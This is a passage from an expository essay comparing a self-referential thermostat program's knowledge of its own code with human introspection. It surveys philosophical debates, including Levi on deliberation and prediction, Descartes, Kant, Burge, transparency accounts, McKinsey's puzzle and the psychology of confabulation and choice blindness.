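We can apply the model to a thermostat that can test its own response to imagined readings but can't read its code. Its sensor has 401 possible readings, and the rule to be tested is that the thermostat switches the heater on at exactly the readings below 18. Checking one reading takes one test, and looking for a reading that refutes the rule takes between one test and 401. To find a correct rule and establish that it is correct, the thermostat has to test all 401 readings even if the first rule it tries is right, and each wrong rule adds more tests. So finding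 a correct rule takes at least as many tests as the longest possible search for a counterexample. Baumgaertner and Molyneux show that this follows from the structure of the tasks, no matter which cases someone tests first.

A thermostat that can read `t < 18` in its code does not need these tests, because a short proof covers every reading. But when the code is complicated and no short proof is available, a program may also have to run parts of itself and look for patterns in the results.

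Baumgaertner and Molyneux doubt that self-consultation is a priori. They think it is more like a scientist's search for a raven that isn't black, except that the cases are imaginary and the data are the thinker's own judgments. By the definition used here, the black-box thermostat's tests are independent of its inputs, since they use nothing from the sensor. But, as with the identity premise, what the tests show about its code depends on its machinery working properly.

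### Can someone who is deciding predict her choice?

A person choosing between the five and the ten faces a version of the program's problem. Some philosophers hold that she cannot sensibly assign probabilities to her own options while she is deliberating. Wolfgang Spohn argued for a view like this in 1977, and Isaac Levi gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. The strong thesis is that she should not assign the options any probabilities at all, although she can be certain that she will choose one of them.

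His main argument is about betting. Suppose someone offers her a bet that costs 99 cents and pays $1 if she takes the ten. She now has four options:

| | Buys the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the ten | $10.01 | $10.00 |
| Takes the five | $4.01 | $5.00 |

At any price below a dollar, she does best to buy the bet and take the ten. If her probability for an event is the highest share of the prize she would pay for such a bet, her probability for taking the ten is 1, and Levi argues that she must then be absolutely certain she will take it. By the weak thesis, the five is then no longer an option for her. The rules of rational choice would therefore never rule out an option, because anything they might reject would already have stopped being one. To avoid this, Levi concludes that she should not assign probabilities to the options she is choosing between.

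Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that her willingness to buy the bet *and* take the ten does not show that she would buy the bet on its own. If she had any doubt about whether she would take the ten, she might refuse to pay. Levi replies that she cannot have this doubt if she controls both choices. He says she can consider the bet "on its own" only when she is not deciding, and he agrees that she can then predict what she will do.

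The example does seem to show that the price she would pay for the bet reflects what she wants to do, not how likely she thought she was to do it. But this may be a reason to stop measuring her beliefs by her bets rather than to deny that she has such beliefs. Levi's conclusion is more limited than the slogan suggests. He allows that she could assign probabilities to her options without contradiction, as long as she does not use them to calculate what her options are worth, but he thinks the probabilities would then be useless to her.

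Alan Hájek disputes this in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), where he rejects the main arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for such probabilities. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a reply, accepts some of his criticisms but says he overlooks the most plausible version of the view. Liu and Price defend the thesis by connecting it with how people know their present states of mind. Someone who asks herself what she will do normally answers by making up her mind, not by looking for evidence about herself.

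The programs in this section support the weak thesis better than the strong one. An ordinary thermostat can be certain that it will print "on", but it is not deliberating, because its output doesn't depend on comparing the alternatives. For an agent that does compare them, the five-and-ten problem shows that ruling out an option too early can be harmful. The chicken rule prevents the agent from ruling out any option before it has chosen. Certainty also causes trouble for an agent that uses probabilities. If it assigns probability 0 to taking the ten, calculating its expected payoff given that it takes the ten requires dividing by zero.

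Nothing so far prevents such an agent from giving the ten a probability of 0.9, or even 0.001. But a small probability can still mislead it. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that is confident it will take the left-hand path, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Since a damaged agent would probably do other foolish things too, it expects going right to end badly, so it always goes left. It may never discover its mistake, because it never goes right while undamaged. One remedy is to make the agent choose at random now and then, so that it sometimes goes right and can learn what happens.

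## What kind of knowledge do people have of their own minds?

If Liu and Price are right, a person choosing between the five and the ten can know which she will take by making up her mind. But people don't decide to have headaches, and they seem to know about their headaches at least as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes eight kinds of account of how people know their own minds, some mainly about sensations and others only about attitudes such as beliefs and intentions. Two accounts that seem to conflict could therefore both be right, but about different mental states.

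Whether this knowledge is a priori depends partly on what counts as experience. If experience is only what the senses provide, someone who knows that she is thinking about Vienna knows it a priori, because she did not have to look or listen. On a broader definition that includes noticing one's own thoughts, her knowledge is a posteriori. The broader definition captures a real difference from arithmetic, because anyone can work out that seven and five are twelve, but nobody else could learn by calculation alone that she is thinking about Vienna.

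### Descartes and the thinker

In his *Meditations* of 1641, René Descartes tried to doubt everything he could. He imagined a powerful evil genius who deceives him about the sky, the earth and his own body. But the genius cannot make him believe falsely that he is thinking, because he must be thinking to believe it, or even to doubt it. So "I am thinking" is certain for as long as he attends to it, and so is "I exist". Philosophers call this argument the *cogito*, Latin for "I think".

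"I am thinking", like "I am here now", is contingent but true whenever anybody thinks it, so there is a good case for calling it a priori. Descartes wanted the same certainty for how things seem to him. Even if he is dreaming and sees no light, he still seems to see one. This knowledge is harder to call a priori, since "I seem to see a light" is not true whenever somebody thinks it. It is supported by the seeming itself, which is experience in the broader sense.

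Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century physicist and writer of aphorisms, objected that Descartes was not entitled to the word "I" in "I think". We say "it is raining" without supposing that there is an "it" that rains, and Lichtenberg suggested that we should say "it thinks" in the same way. On this view, Descartes established only that there is thinking. David Hume had already reported that when he looked into himself he found particular perceptions and never a self that had them. Howell (2006), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Reference*, argues that the self can be peculiarly elusive, as Hume found, while judgements such as "I am thinking" are still certain, as Descartes held.

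The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that we can say "there is thinking" without referring to a thinker. Suppose there is a thought that it is raining and a thought that it is cold. Anna can conclude that it is raining and cold if both thoughts are hers, but perhaps nobody can if one is hers and the other is Ben's. Something has to distinguish the two situations, and the obvious candidate is a thinker. Lichtenberg could answer that Anna's thoughts only need the right connections with one another. Either way, Descartes learns very little from the cogito about what he is. It does not show that he existed yesterday, or that he could exist without a body.

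### Kant on the "I" and the inner life

Kant distinguished two kinds of self-consciousness. He held that "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's thoughts and perceptions, since otherwise they would be nothing to her. Someone who hears a tune, for example, has to connect the earlier notes with the later ones as notes that she is hearing. This makes her conscious that she exists, but gives her no information about what she is.

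In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant criticized earlier philosophers for inferring from the fact that the same "I" occurs in every thought that the soul is a single, indivisible thing. This is like concluding that one person wrote all of a company's letters because they all carry the same signature.

People do have substantial knowledge of their inner states, such as that they were bored and then became anxious. Kant thought that they get it through *inner sense*, which presents their states in an order in time. This knowledge is a posteriori, and it is knowledge of the mind as it appears, just as physics is knowledge of objects as they appear. In the second edition of the *Critique*, in 1787, he added an argument that it also depends on awareness of objects outside the mind:

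1. I am aware of my inner states as having a definite order in time.
2. I can be aware of this order only in relation to something that lasts while the states change.
3. Nothing I find in inner sense lasts. Thoughts and feelings replace one another, and the bare "I" is not something I observe.
4. So I must perceive lasting things outside me, in space.

Kant held that people can place their feelings in time only because those feelings belong to a world of lasting things. For example, a woman may remember that her worry came before her relief because she was worried on the way to the clinic and relieved on the bus home. The clinic, the road and the bus continued to exist as her mood changed. If Kant is right, nobody could know their own inner life without knowing something about the outer world, although any particular perception of that world may still be a dream. Descartes, by contrast, had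 thought that the inner life was certain and the outer world doubtful.

Barry Stroud raised the now-standard objection to arguments of this type. The woman may have to believe that she perceives lasting objects, or seem to perceive them, to put her feelings in order, but it would not follow that any such objects exist. Kant could reply that he means objects in the world of appearances, where the gap between how things must appear to us and how they are is smaller. But that reply would not prove that there is a world independent of minds.

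The bare "I think" is hard to classify as either a priori or empirical. Kant called it an empirical proposition, because a person is conscious of thinking only when she has something to think about, but he denied that the "I" in it comes from experience. He did not count it as knowledge of oneself.

### Judgements that make themselves true

Burge found a larger group of judgements that resemble the cogito. One of his examples, from 1988, is "I think, with this very thought, that writing requires concentration." Making this judgement includes thinking that writing requires concentration, so the judgement is true whenever anyone makes it, much as the sentence "This sentence contains the word 'Vienna'" is true whenever anyone writes it.

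Burge called such judgements *self-verifying*. They are more informative than Descartes's "I am thinking", because they include what the person is thinking. But the group is narrow. It excludes "I believe that writing requires concentration", since people can entertain a thought without believing it. It also excludes "I was thinking about writing a minute ago" and "I am angry".

The main objection is that a judgement can be infallible without being knowledge. A student who copies a theorem from the board without understanding the proof has written something that could not be false, but she doesn't know that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* raises this problem and notes that Burge answered it in 1996 with the idea of entitlement. He argued that a rational person has a duty to keep her beliefs consistent and in line with her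 evidence. She can do this only if she relies on her judgements about which beliefs she has, so she is entitled to rely on them.

This argument covers ordinary beliefs as well as self-verifying thoughts. But Burge's defenders still have to explain why needing self-knowledge in order to reason should make our judgements about ourselves likely to be true. A detective may need honest witnesses to do her job, but that does not mean she has any.

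If Burge is right, a person's warrant for a self-verifying judgement does not rest on evidence about herself, so it is closer to a priori than to a posteriori. Unlike the warrant for a theorem, only she can have it, and only while she is having the thought.

### Looking outward to find a belief

Gareth Evans (1982) observed that people often answer questions about their minds without attending to their minds. A person asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" considers armies, alliances and governments, just as she would if asked whether there will be one. If she concludes that there will be, she answers that she believes so. Philosophers call this method *transparency*, because she looks through her belief to what it is about.

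*Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) gives three points in favour of this method. Its answers are very likely to match what the person believes. It works only for oneself, because a person's view of Eastern Europe tells her little or nothing about what anyone else believes. It also requires no special faculty of introspection.

However, the fact that armies are moving is evidence about war, and it seems to be no evidence at all about her state of mind. *The Puzzle of Transparency* asks how considering a question that is not about our minds can tell us what is in them. Alex Byrne's answer is that people follow a rule of inference:

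p, so I believe that p.

The inference from "p" to "I believe that p" is a bad argument about the world, since there are countless truths that nobody believes. But people can reason *from* a premise only if they believe it, so anyone who makes this inference ends up with a true belief about herself, even if the premise is false. Someone who wrongly thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, would be right to infer that she believes it is.

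Matthew Boyle objects that the inference would not look reasonable to the person making it, because she can see that the premise does not support the conclusion. Richard Moran avoids this objection by treating the method as an exercise of responsibility. If a person's beliefs are up to her, in the sense that she forms them by weighing reasons, she can find out whether she believes something by deciding whether it is true.

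Nishi Shah and David Velleman have a different worry about both versions, which is that considering the question may create a belief. Suppose someone wants to know whether she believed, before anyone asked, that the library closes at six. If she thinks about the library's hours and concludes that it does, she learns only that she believes it now. She cannot avoid this by resolving to draw no new conclusions, because she would have to know which conclusions she had already drawn. Critics also doubt that the method extends to desires, or to beliefs that people hold with less than full confidence.

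Supporters of transparency disagree about whether its results are a priori. Byrne treats them as empirical knowledge, and Moran does not. The results are hard to classify partly because the method has two stages. First, a person answers a question, either empirically, as when they use newspapers to decide whether there will be a war, or a priori, as when they use arithmetic to decide whether 91 is prime. Then they move from the answer to a conclusion about their own belief, such as from "91 is not prime" to "I believe that 91 is not prime". This second stage needs no further evidence in either case.

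### Introspection as a detector

David Armstrong thought introspection was much like ordinary perception. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), he described it as a "self-scanning process" in the brain. The process takes a mental state, such as a belief or a pain, as input and produces a belief that one is in that state. The person's belief counts as knowledge if the process is reliable, even if she knows nothing about it, just as a reliabilist would say of her eyesight.

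On this account, self-knowledge is a posteriori and can be wrong. The scanner is distinct from the state it scans, so either could occur without the other. *Armstrong et al. on inner sense* (Byrne and Paul 2015) lists cases that seem to show such errors. Hypochondriacs complain of sore feet, and some patients with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see. Armstrong even allowed that a scanner could in principle connect to someone else's mind. This possibility is similar to the crossed nerves that cause trouble for immunity to error through misidentification.

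Sydney Shoemaker objected that if introspection were a detector, it could break down completely in a person who remained perfectly rational. Such a person, whom he called *self-blind*, would have beliefs and pains but could learn about them only as other people do, from her behaviour. She might see snow and sincerely say "It is snowing, but I don't believe that it is", or watch herself reach for the aspirin without any idea that she was in pain. Shoemaker argued that no rational person who understood what beliefs and pains are could be like this, and that for such a person, being in pain already includes believing that she is.

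Amy Kind replied that even if every rational person can know her own mind, she might still do so through an inner detector. Shoemaker's argument is also stronger for beliefs than for pains. A rational person has to keep track of her beliefs to correct them, but it is less obvious that she could know where she is in pain through reason alone.

### McKinsey's puzzle

If knowledge of one's thoughts is a priori even in the narrow sense, a strange conclusion may follow. Many philosophers accept *externalism* about the content of thoughts, the view that what a person thinks depends partly on her surroundings. Their usual example is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps, which we can call twater, has a different chemical structure. People there also say "water", but they mean twater. An Earth woman and her double on Twin Earth could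 be exactly alike on the inside, apart from the water in their bodies, yet one would be thinking about water and the other about twater.

In 1991, Michael McKinsey argued that externalism conflicts with the special knowledge people have of their thoughts. He counted as a priori anything a person can find out just by thinking, without investigating the world. His argument takes roughly this form:

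1. I can know a priori that I am thinking that water is wet.
2. I can know a priori, from the philosophical argument for externalism, that nobody could think this without some connection to water in her surroundings.
3. So I can know a priori that my surroundings contain, or once contained, water.

The third line seems absurd, because people have to look to find out whether there is any water. In *Outsmarting the McKinsey-Brown argument?*, Noordhof describes the resulting dilemma for externalists, who must either give up our privileged access to our own minds or accept that we have privileged access to the world.

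One reply rejects the second premise. Twin Earth shows that thoughts depend on surroundings in some way, but finding out what a particular thought depends on takes investigation. Chemists once believed that burning objects released a substance called phlogiston, and they had thoughts about phlogiston although there was none. A scientist on a dry planet might work out the theory of hydrogen and oxygen and think about water without ever having met it. So the most a person could know a priori is that either her surroundings contain water or she acquired the concept in some other way. Knowing this a priori would be much less surprising, though it may still be too much for a strict sceptic, since some of the other ways also involve an outside world.

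Crispin Wright and Martin Davies replied without rejecting either premise. They argued that a valid argument does not always pass the justification for its premises on to its conclusion. Suppose a zoo visitor sees a striped animal and concludes that it is a zebra, and therefore not a painted mule. The conclusion follows, but looking at the stripes gives her no new reason to reject the painted mule, because the stripes support "zebra" only if she is already entitled to assume that nobody has been painting mules. In the same way, a person may be entitled to say that she is thinking about water only if she is already entitled to assume that her word "water" has the right connection to the world. If so, she cannot use the claim that she is thinking about water to establish that connection.

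The second reply seems to explain better why the argument looks like a trick. But if a person's right to say what she thinks depends on an assumption about her surroundings, as this reply implies, her self-knowledge is less independent of the world than Descartes supposed.

Twin Earth also shows how little a self-verifying judgement requires. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* describes Paul Boghossian's case in which someone moves Smith from Earth to Twin Earth and back without telling him. After some years in each place, his "water" thoughts become about the local liquid. Each time he judges "I am thinking that water is wet", he is right, because the judgement contains whatever thought he is having. But if he later learns of the moves and not their dates, he cannot tell whether last year's thoughts were about water or twater. Burge can answer that knowing what one is thinking doesn't require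 being able to distinguish it from every alternative, just as people can see that there is a goldfinch in the garden without being able to rule out a perfect mechanical copy.

### The reasons people give

None of these accounts implies that people know *why* they think and act as they do. Psychologists have tested whether people do by changing something that affects their choices and then asking them for their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) contains the best-known collection of these experiments.

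In one study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. In a similar study, 378 people chose among four different nightgowns, and they again favored the one on the right. Nobody in either study mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered, often with a worried look.

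People also reported influences that had not occurred. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional effect the students reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the effect.

The most revealing experiment is one that Nisbett carried out with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would affect their own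 ratings. Nisbett and Wilson compared the averages, using correlations in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

| Quality | Women's reports and actual effects | Women's reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women were accurate about intelligence, but the outsiders were just as accurate, at 0.98. For the other qualities, the women's reports were almost unrelated to what had influenced them, but still resembled the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from a shared stock of theories about what usually causes what. Both groups got the intelligence question right because everyone knows that good academic results suggest intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson called these theories "a priori" because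 people hold them before they meet the case in question. This is the weak, Bayesian sense of the term, since many of the theories come from culture and experience.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers in the stockings study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Their reason, "It seemed the best", may also have been incomplete rather than false. If a shopper compares each pair with the previous one and keeps the later pair when she sees no difference, position affects her only through these comparisons.

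Critics have objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that they used unsuitable statistical tests. Each figure in the table compares only five pairs of averages. If one woman disliked clumsy people and another found them endearing, both could have reported this correctly, and the averages would have hidden it. A later reanalysis of the study found clear evidence that the women had some access to what had influenced them. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism with the view of Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who in 1984 defended verbal reports as a rich source of data. Ericsson and Simon trusted what people say while working on a problem more than their later explanations.

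### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested people's explanations of their choices. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. But in three of the 15 trials, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

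Participants spotted only 13% of the swaps at the time. In most of the other cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so those features could not have been the reason for their choice. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. They also compared the explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs and, according to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, found no significant difference in certainty, detail, emotion or complexity.

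Later experiments found the same effect with sounds, tastes, smells and touch, and with moral and political opinions, where people have more at stake than in a choice between strangers' faces. In the study of adolescents and children, it made no difference whether the choices were about the participants themselves.

The size of the effect depends on what counts as noticing a swap. When the experimenters also counted what participants said after the 2005 experiment, the share of undetected swaps fell from 87% to 70%. Some people may have noticed but been too polite to mention it, or the questions may have made them suspicious afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence, partly from pupil size, that people can detect a swap without reporting it.

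Choice blindness shows that people can explain a choice fluently and confidently without drawing on any memory of making it. It is weaker evidence about how people explain choices they did make. Someone handed a photograph of a face she did not choose has been misled about what she did a few seconds ago. Her reasons may be a sincere attempt to make sense of the photograph in her hand, and they might also correctly describe what she likes about it now.

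### Why causes are harder to know than thoughts

The errors in these experiments mostly concern what produced a judgement. A woman who prefers the stockings on the right can still be correct that she prefers them. Nisbett and Wilson accepted this distinction, writing that people know what they are attending to and what their current sensations are, and know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They doubted that people have access to the process that leads to these results. For example, when someone asks for your mother's maiden name, the name comes to mind, but you have no idea how you retrieved it.

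Wilson later narrowed the claim further. In a 2002 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he conceded that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious, and that "the Nisbett and Wilson argument was wrong about such cases". For example, someone who takes an umbrella because she has just thought it will rain can usually say why she took it.

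Causes would be harder to know even if introspection had no defects. Saying that position influenced a shopper means that she might have chosen differently if the stockings had been in another order. She saw them in only one order, so even if she could observe every conscious thought she had at the counter without error, she would not observe what she would have done otherwise. The experimenters discovered the effect because they could compare many shoppers.

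Some philosophers think that we learn about many of our attitudes in a similarly indirect way. Krista Lawlor describes a woman called Katherine, who finds the words "have another" running through her mind as she stands by her son's crib. She can't tell from the words alone whether she wants a second child or is only daydreaming. So she imagines holding a new baby, notices that this makes her happy, and infers that she does want one. Her evidence is private, but a friend might reason about her in the same way, and her conclusion is clearly a posteriori. This account seems right for some deep or half-formed desires, but it is less convincing for simple thoughts, such as the thought that the kettle is boiling.

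### Can people be wrong about what they are experiencing now?

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people make large mistakes about their present experience, not just about the causes of their choices. Someone may not know why they chose a pair of socks, and he argues that they can also be badly wrong about what it is like for them to look at the socks.

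Schwitzgebel's clearest example is vision. People can make out precise shapes and colours only within one or two degrees of the point they are looking at, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. Yet most people say that at any moment they see a fairly wide area, perhaps a square foot of a desk, in sharp detail. Schwitzgebel describes a test suggested by Daniel Dennett, in which a person stares straight ahead, holds a playing card at arm's length just out of view, and moves it slowly towards the centre. Most people are astonished at how close to the centre it has to be before they can tell a jack from a queen. Schwitzgebel suspects that when people ask themselves whether a stapler on the desk looks clear, and then whether a pen does, they move their eyes to each in turn, find each one clear, and conclude that they saw both clearly at once.

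Schwitzgebel admits that the card only shows what people can *detect*. Their experience might still be sharp at the edges if the brain fills in the detail from memory and expectation, although he doubts that it is. His examples from emotion also allow another explanation. When his wife says he seems angry about the dishes, he looks inward, finds no anger and tells her so, but he thinks she is usually right. He might be angry without feeling it, or he might feel something and give it the wrong name. Schwitzgebel replies that it would be strange if all mistakes about emotion were of these two kinds and none were about the feeling itself.

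Schwitzgebel grants that some judgements about experience are hard to get wrong. Someone who looks at a bright red object in good light can be confident that she is experiencing red, but she can be just as confident that a red object is in front of her. If we take dreams and meddling brain surgeons seriously enough to doubt the object, he argues, we should also admit that they could produce the judgement "I am experiencing red" without the experience. He dismisses judgements that nothing could make false, such as Burge's, as "simply banal cases of self-fulfillment".

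That seems too dismissive as a reply to Burge, who wanted to explain how a person can know what she is thinking and did not claim that this was an impressive achievement. But it does show that her certainty about "I am thinking that writing requires concentration" doesn't support her opinions about the edges of her visual field.

Nobody has found a good way to measure how often people are wrong about their experience. Scientists can identify pain in a brain scan only because earlier subjects said when they were in pain, so the scan cannot provide a fully independent check on such reports. In 2007, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt published a study of one person's reports of her experience at particular moments. After they had examined the reports together in detail, Hurlburt remained optimistic about introspection and Schwitzgebel sceptical.

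The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Phenomenology* proposes a position between theirs, on which introspection reveals the more obvious features of experience but not its underlying nature. A person could then know by introspection that she is thinking about Vienna, but she would need further argument to find out whether the experience involves anything more than the words and pictures that go through her mind.

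## Where do the two kinds of self-knowledge differ?

A person can know that she is thinking about Vienna while knowing almost nothing about the brain processes that produced the thought. By contrast, a thermostat with its own source code has the whole procedure, but the code does not include the temperature reading that the thermostat is currently processing.

The table compares the two, assuming that the program also has the identity premise and some ability to reason.

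| | Program with its own source code | Person who introspects |
|---|---|---|
| What do they know? | A standing set of instructions, in full | Some of their current states, such as a pain, a thought or a belief |
| How do they know it? | By working out the text from coded knowledge and reasoning about it | By having the thought, considering the facts or noticing the state, depending on the theory |
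| What justifies it? | Mathematics, for what the code does; a reliable programmer and machine, for the claim that the code is its own | Perhaps entitlement, perhaps a reliable inner detector |
| How can it go wrong? | An outdated string, a memory fault or a faulty interpreter | Mistaken causes, invented reasons and perhaps errors about experience itself |
| Could others know it equally well? | Yes, if they have the text | Usually not, because they have to rely on what the person says and does |

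The first row makes the contrast look larger than it is because it compares different kinds of things. A headache is a passing state, and the program's nearest equivalent is the reading it has just received. The program's "I am receiving 17" can be true when the room is really at 25 degrees, just as a person's "I seem to see a light" can be true when there is no light. The human equivalent of source code would be a full account of how a person's mind works, which nobody gets by introspection. The program therefore knows its instructions far better than a person knows how their own mind works, but it has no obvious advantage in knowing its present states.

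People know a good deal about how they usually behave. Someone who knows she is grumpy most mornings has what Case calls higher-level self-knowledge. She learned this from experience and from other people's complaints, without any description of her neurons. A program has to derive such knowledge from its code, which can take a long time, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for doing so.

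Errors in self-knowledge are also easier to find in the program's case. An engineer can compare the string in a thermostat with the program on its chip, character by character, and any difference is a mistake. Nobody has a similar record to check against a person's report that her whole desk looks sharp.

### Is introspection private in a way that code is not?

Anyone who has *c* and knows the rules of Python can deduce what the thermostat will do at 17 degrees, and an engineer with a faster computer can deduce it sooner than the thermostat can. Introspection seems quite different. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which other people can only infer from outward signs such as your face, your words or physiological measurements. Philosophers call your advantage over them *privileged access*.

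Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, use this advantage to define introspection for artificial systems. A system introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Suppose someone takes a patient's temperature while she is asleep, and she wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly says that she has a fever. Her fever caused the report, but the definition excludes cases like this because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too.

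By this standard, a thermostat does not introspect when it works out its own code if the same code is printed in its manual. But suppose the manufacturer keeps the code secret and stores it encrypted on the chip, with a key that only the program can use. The thermostat still gets its code in a few steps, whereas an outsider would have to break the encryption. The thermostat would now seem to meet the definition, although it reasons about the code in the same way as before. Whether a program's code is public therefore depends on who else has a copy or can easily make one.

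The privacy of hunger also depends partly on circumstances. A doctor with a good enough scanner might detect a patient's hunger before the patient did, and Schwitzgebel thinks his wife is already a better judge of his anger than he is. A person's advantage over others in knowing her own mind varies with the mental state and with the instruments other people have.

Another part of the privacy comes from the word "I", and the thermostat has this part too. An engineer who sees its reading on a screen can conclude that the thermostat at 12 Mill Lane is receiving 17, but only that thermostat can express the fact as "I am receiving 17".

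The best argument that the two differ in kind is about feeling. A person knows her hunger by feeling it, and nobody else can feel it, however much they know about her. The thermostat's reading is a number, which a technician can copy to another machine without losing anything. If even a perfect record of a person's hunger would leave something out, human self-knowledge includes something that the program's does not. Philosophers disagree about whether such a record would leave anything out. Armstrong holds that introspection is a scanner that could in principle connect to someone else's mind, so hunger is private only because of how people's brains are wired.

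### Are people uncertain about their own source code?

The LessWrong post *Three questions about source code uncertainty* begins with its author's confusion about how theories of programs that know their own source code apply to people, or even to programs that don't know theirs. The author asks whether they are uncertain about their own source code, what kind of uncertainty that would be, and how to handle it mathematically.

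One reader argued that you don't know your own source code. If you did, you could start uploading your mind to a computer immediately, given the resources, and you don't know how to do that. Knowing that *some* program could do what your brain does isn't enough, just as knowing that a program runs on Java doesn't tell you its code.

The three obvious answers to the second question are that the ignorance is empirical, logical, or self-locating. We can choose among them by asking what would remove it. People remove empirical ignorance by observing, logical ignorance by reasoning, and self-locating ignorance by finding out which of several things they are.

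The simplest answer is that people's ignorance of their own source code is empirical, so thinking harder would not make up for the missing observations. One reader pointed out that nothing prevents people in principle from learning their source code, but that they lacked a scanner able to watch many neighbouring neurons individually in real time.

Another reader divided a person's ignorance of her own program into two parts. Her behaviour so far rules out many possible programs, but she can't work out which ones. The reader called this logical uncertainty and compared it to being unable to calculate the millionth digit of π. Even if she could work it out, many programs would still fit everything she had ever done and differ only in situations she had never met. The reader thought she could be any of these, and called this part of her ignorance *indexical*, or self-locating.

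The logical part of this answer seems right, but the indexical part looks like ordinary empirical ignorance. The reader was thinking of copies of one person in different possible worlds, each copy with a different program. Unlike Lewis's two gods, someone who does not know which of those worlds is actual lacks ordinary information about it. She could get some of that information by putting herself in a new situation and observing what she does.

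The reader added that if the program could not exceed a certain size, there would be only finitely many candidates, and experience could in principle rule out all but one. This would fail if she were living in a simulation, because she could not then infer the size of her program from her body. But even with a known limit, behaviour cannot always identify a single program text, because different texts can produce the same behaviour, as the thermostat's rule and its equivalent lookup table do.

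On the third question, one reader doubted that ordinary probability theory could handle this kind of uncertainty. There are two standard ways to calculate the probability that A and B are both true:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

The two calculations should always agree, but they seem to give different answers when A is the claim "I am calculating this by the first method", because A is true if the person uses the first method and false if she uses the second.

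This looks more like a problem about timing than a contradiction. Before she begins, she can be unsure which method she will use, and the two methods agree about a person in that state. When she begins, she gets new information about A. The example does show that a reasoner can change the fact she is assessing by how she assesses it, much as the contrary thermostat does with its output.

### What would a complete brain scan change?

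Suppose a hospital records every neuron and connection in a woman's brain and gives her the file, with an accurate account of how neurons work. As one of the post's readers predicted, her uncertainty about herself would become more like logical uncertainty. She could look up some answers, but she would not know everything the file implied. To find out how she would respond to a marriage proposal, she might have to simulate herself hearing it, and the simulation might not finish before she had to reply.

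If the hospital scanned thirty patients and lost the labels, she would also have a self-locating problem, because she could study all thirty files and still not know which one described her. She might look for the file that contained her memory of a certain birthday, or ask the technician, but either way she would be relying on experience. Even if her file were labeled, she would depend on whoever labeled it, as the thermostat depends on its programmer.

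The file would also go out of date. Running the thermostat program does not change its instructions, but a brain changes its connections as it learns, and reading the file would presumably change them too. At best, the file would describe the woman as she was on the day of the scan. If she used it to predict her own behavior years later, she could make the same kind of mistake as the thermostat whose string still gives the threshold as 18.

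Some readers of the post doubted that brains have source code. A programmer writes a program's source code and an interpreter runs it, so it is clear what the code is. Nobody wrote the brain's code, and it is unclear where its program would end and the machine would begin. One reader asked whether the source code would include the growth of neurons or the release of serotonin, a signalling chemical. Another thought that any computable mathematical description of a thing could count as its code.

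On that generous definition, the woman has many source codes. One might describe her neurons and another her molecules, and there is no original that makes one of them the right one. She could use any accurate description to predict herself, if she had enough time. But a complete description of her neurons could still leave out facts about her molecules, whereas a copy of a program's text is complete when it has every character.

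The scan would not replace introspection either. Her doctor could learn everything in the file as well as she could. If she had a headache during the scan, someone might be able to tell from the file, but only if they had learned from other people's reports which patterns of activity go with headaches. She would know about the headache without opening the file. The scan would give her something like the program's kind of self-knowledge in addition to her own.

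### Can a program know what it is doing now?

The converse question is whether a program can have the person's kind of self-knowledge. The text in `code` is the same before and after a reading arrives. The thermostat can compute from this text that *if* the reading is 17, `t` will be 17 when it reaches the fourth line and the output will be "on", but it can't compute that it is on the fourth line now.

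Smith (1984) argues in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* that a program's description of itself is useless unless it is systematically connected to the program. Without that connection, the program is like a drunk who lectures people about the evils of drink without realising that the lecture applies to him.

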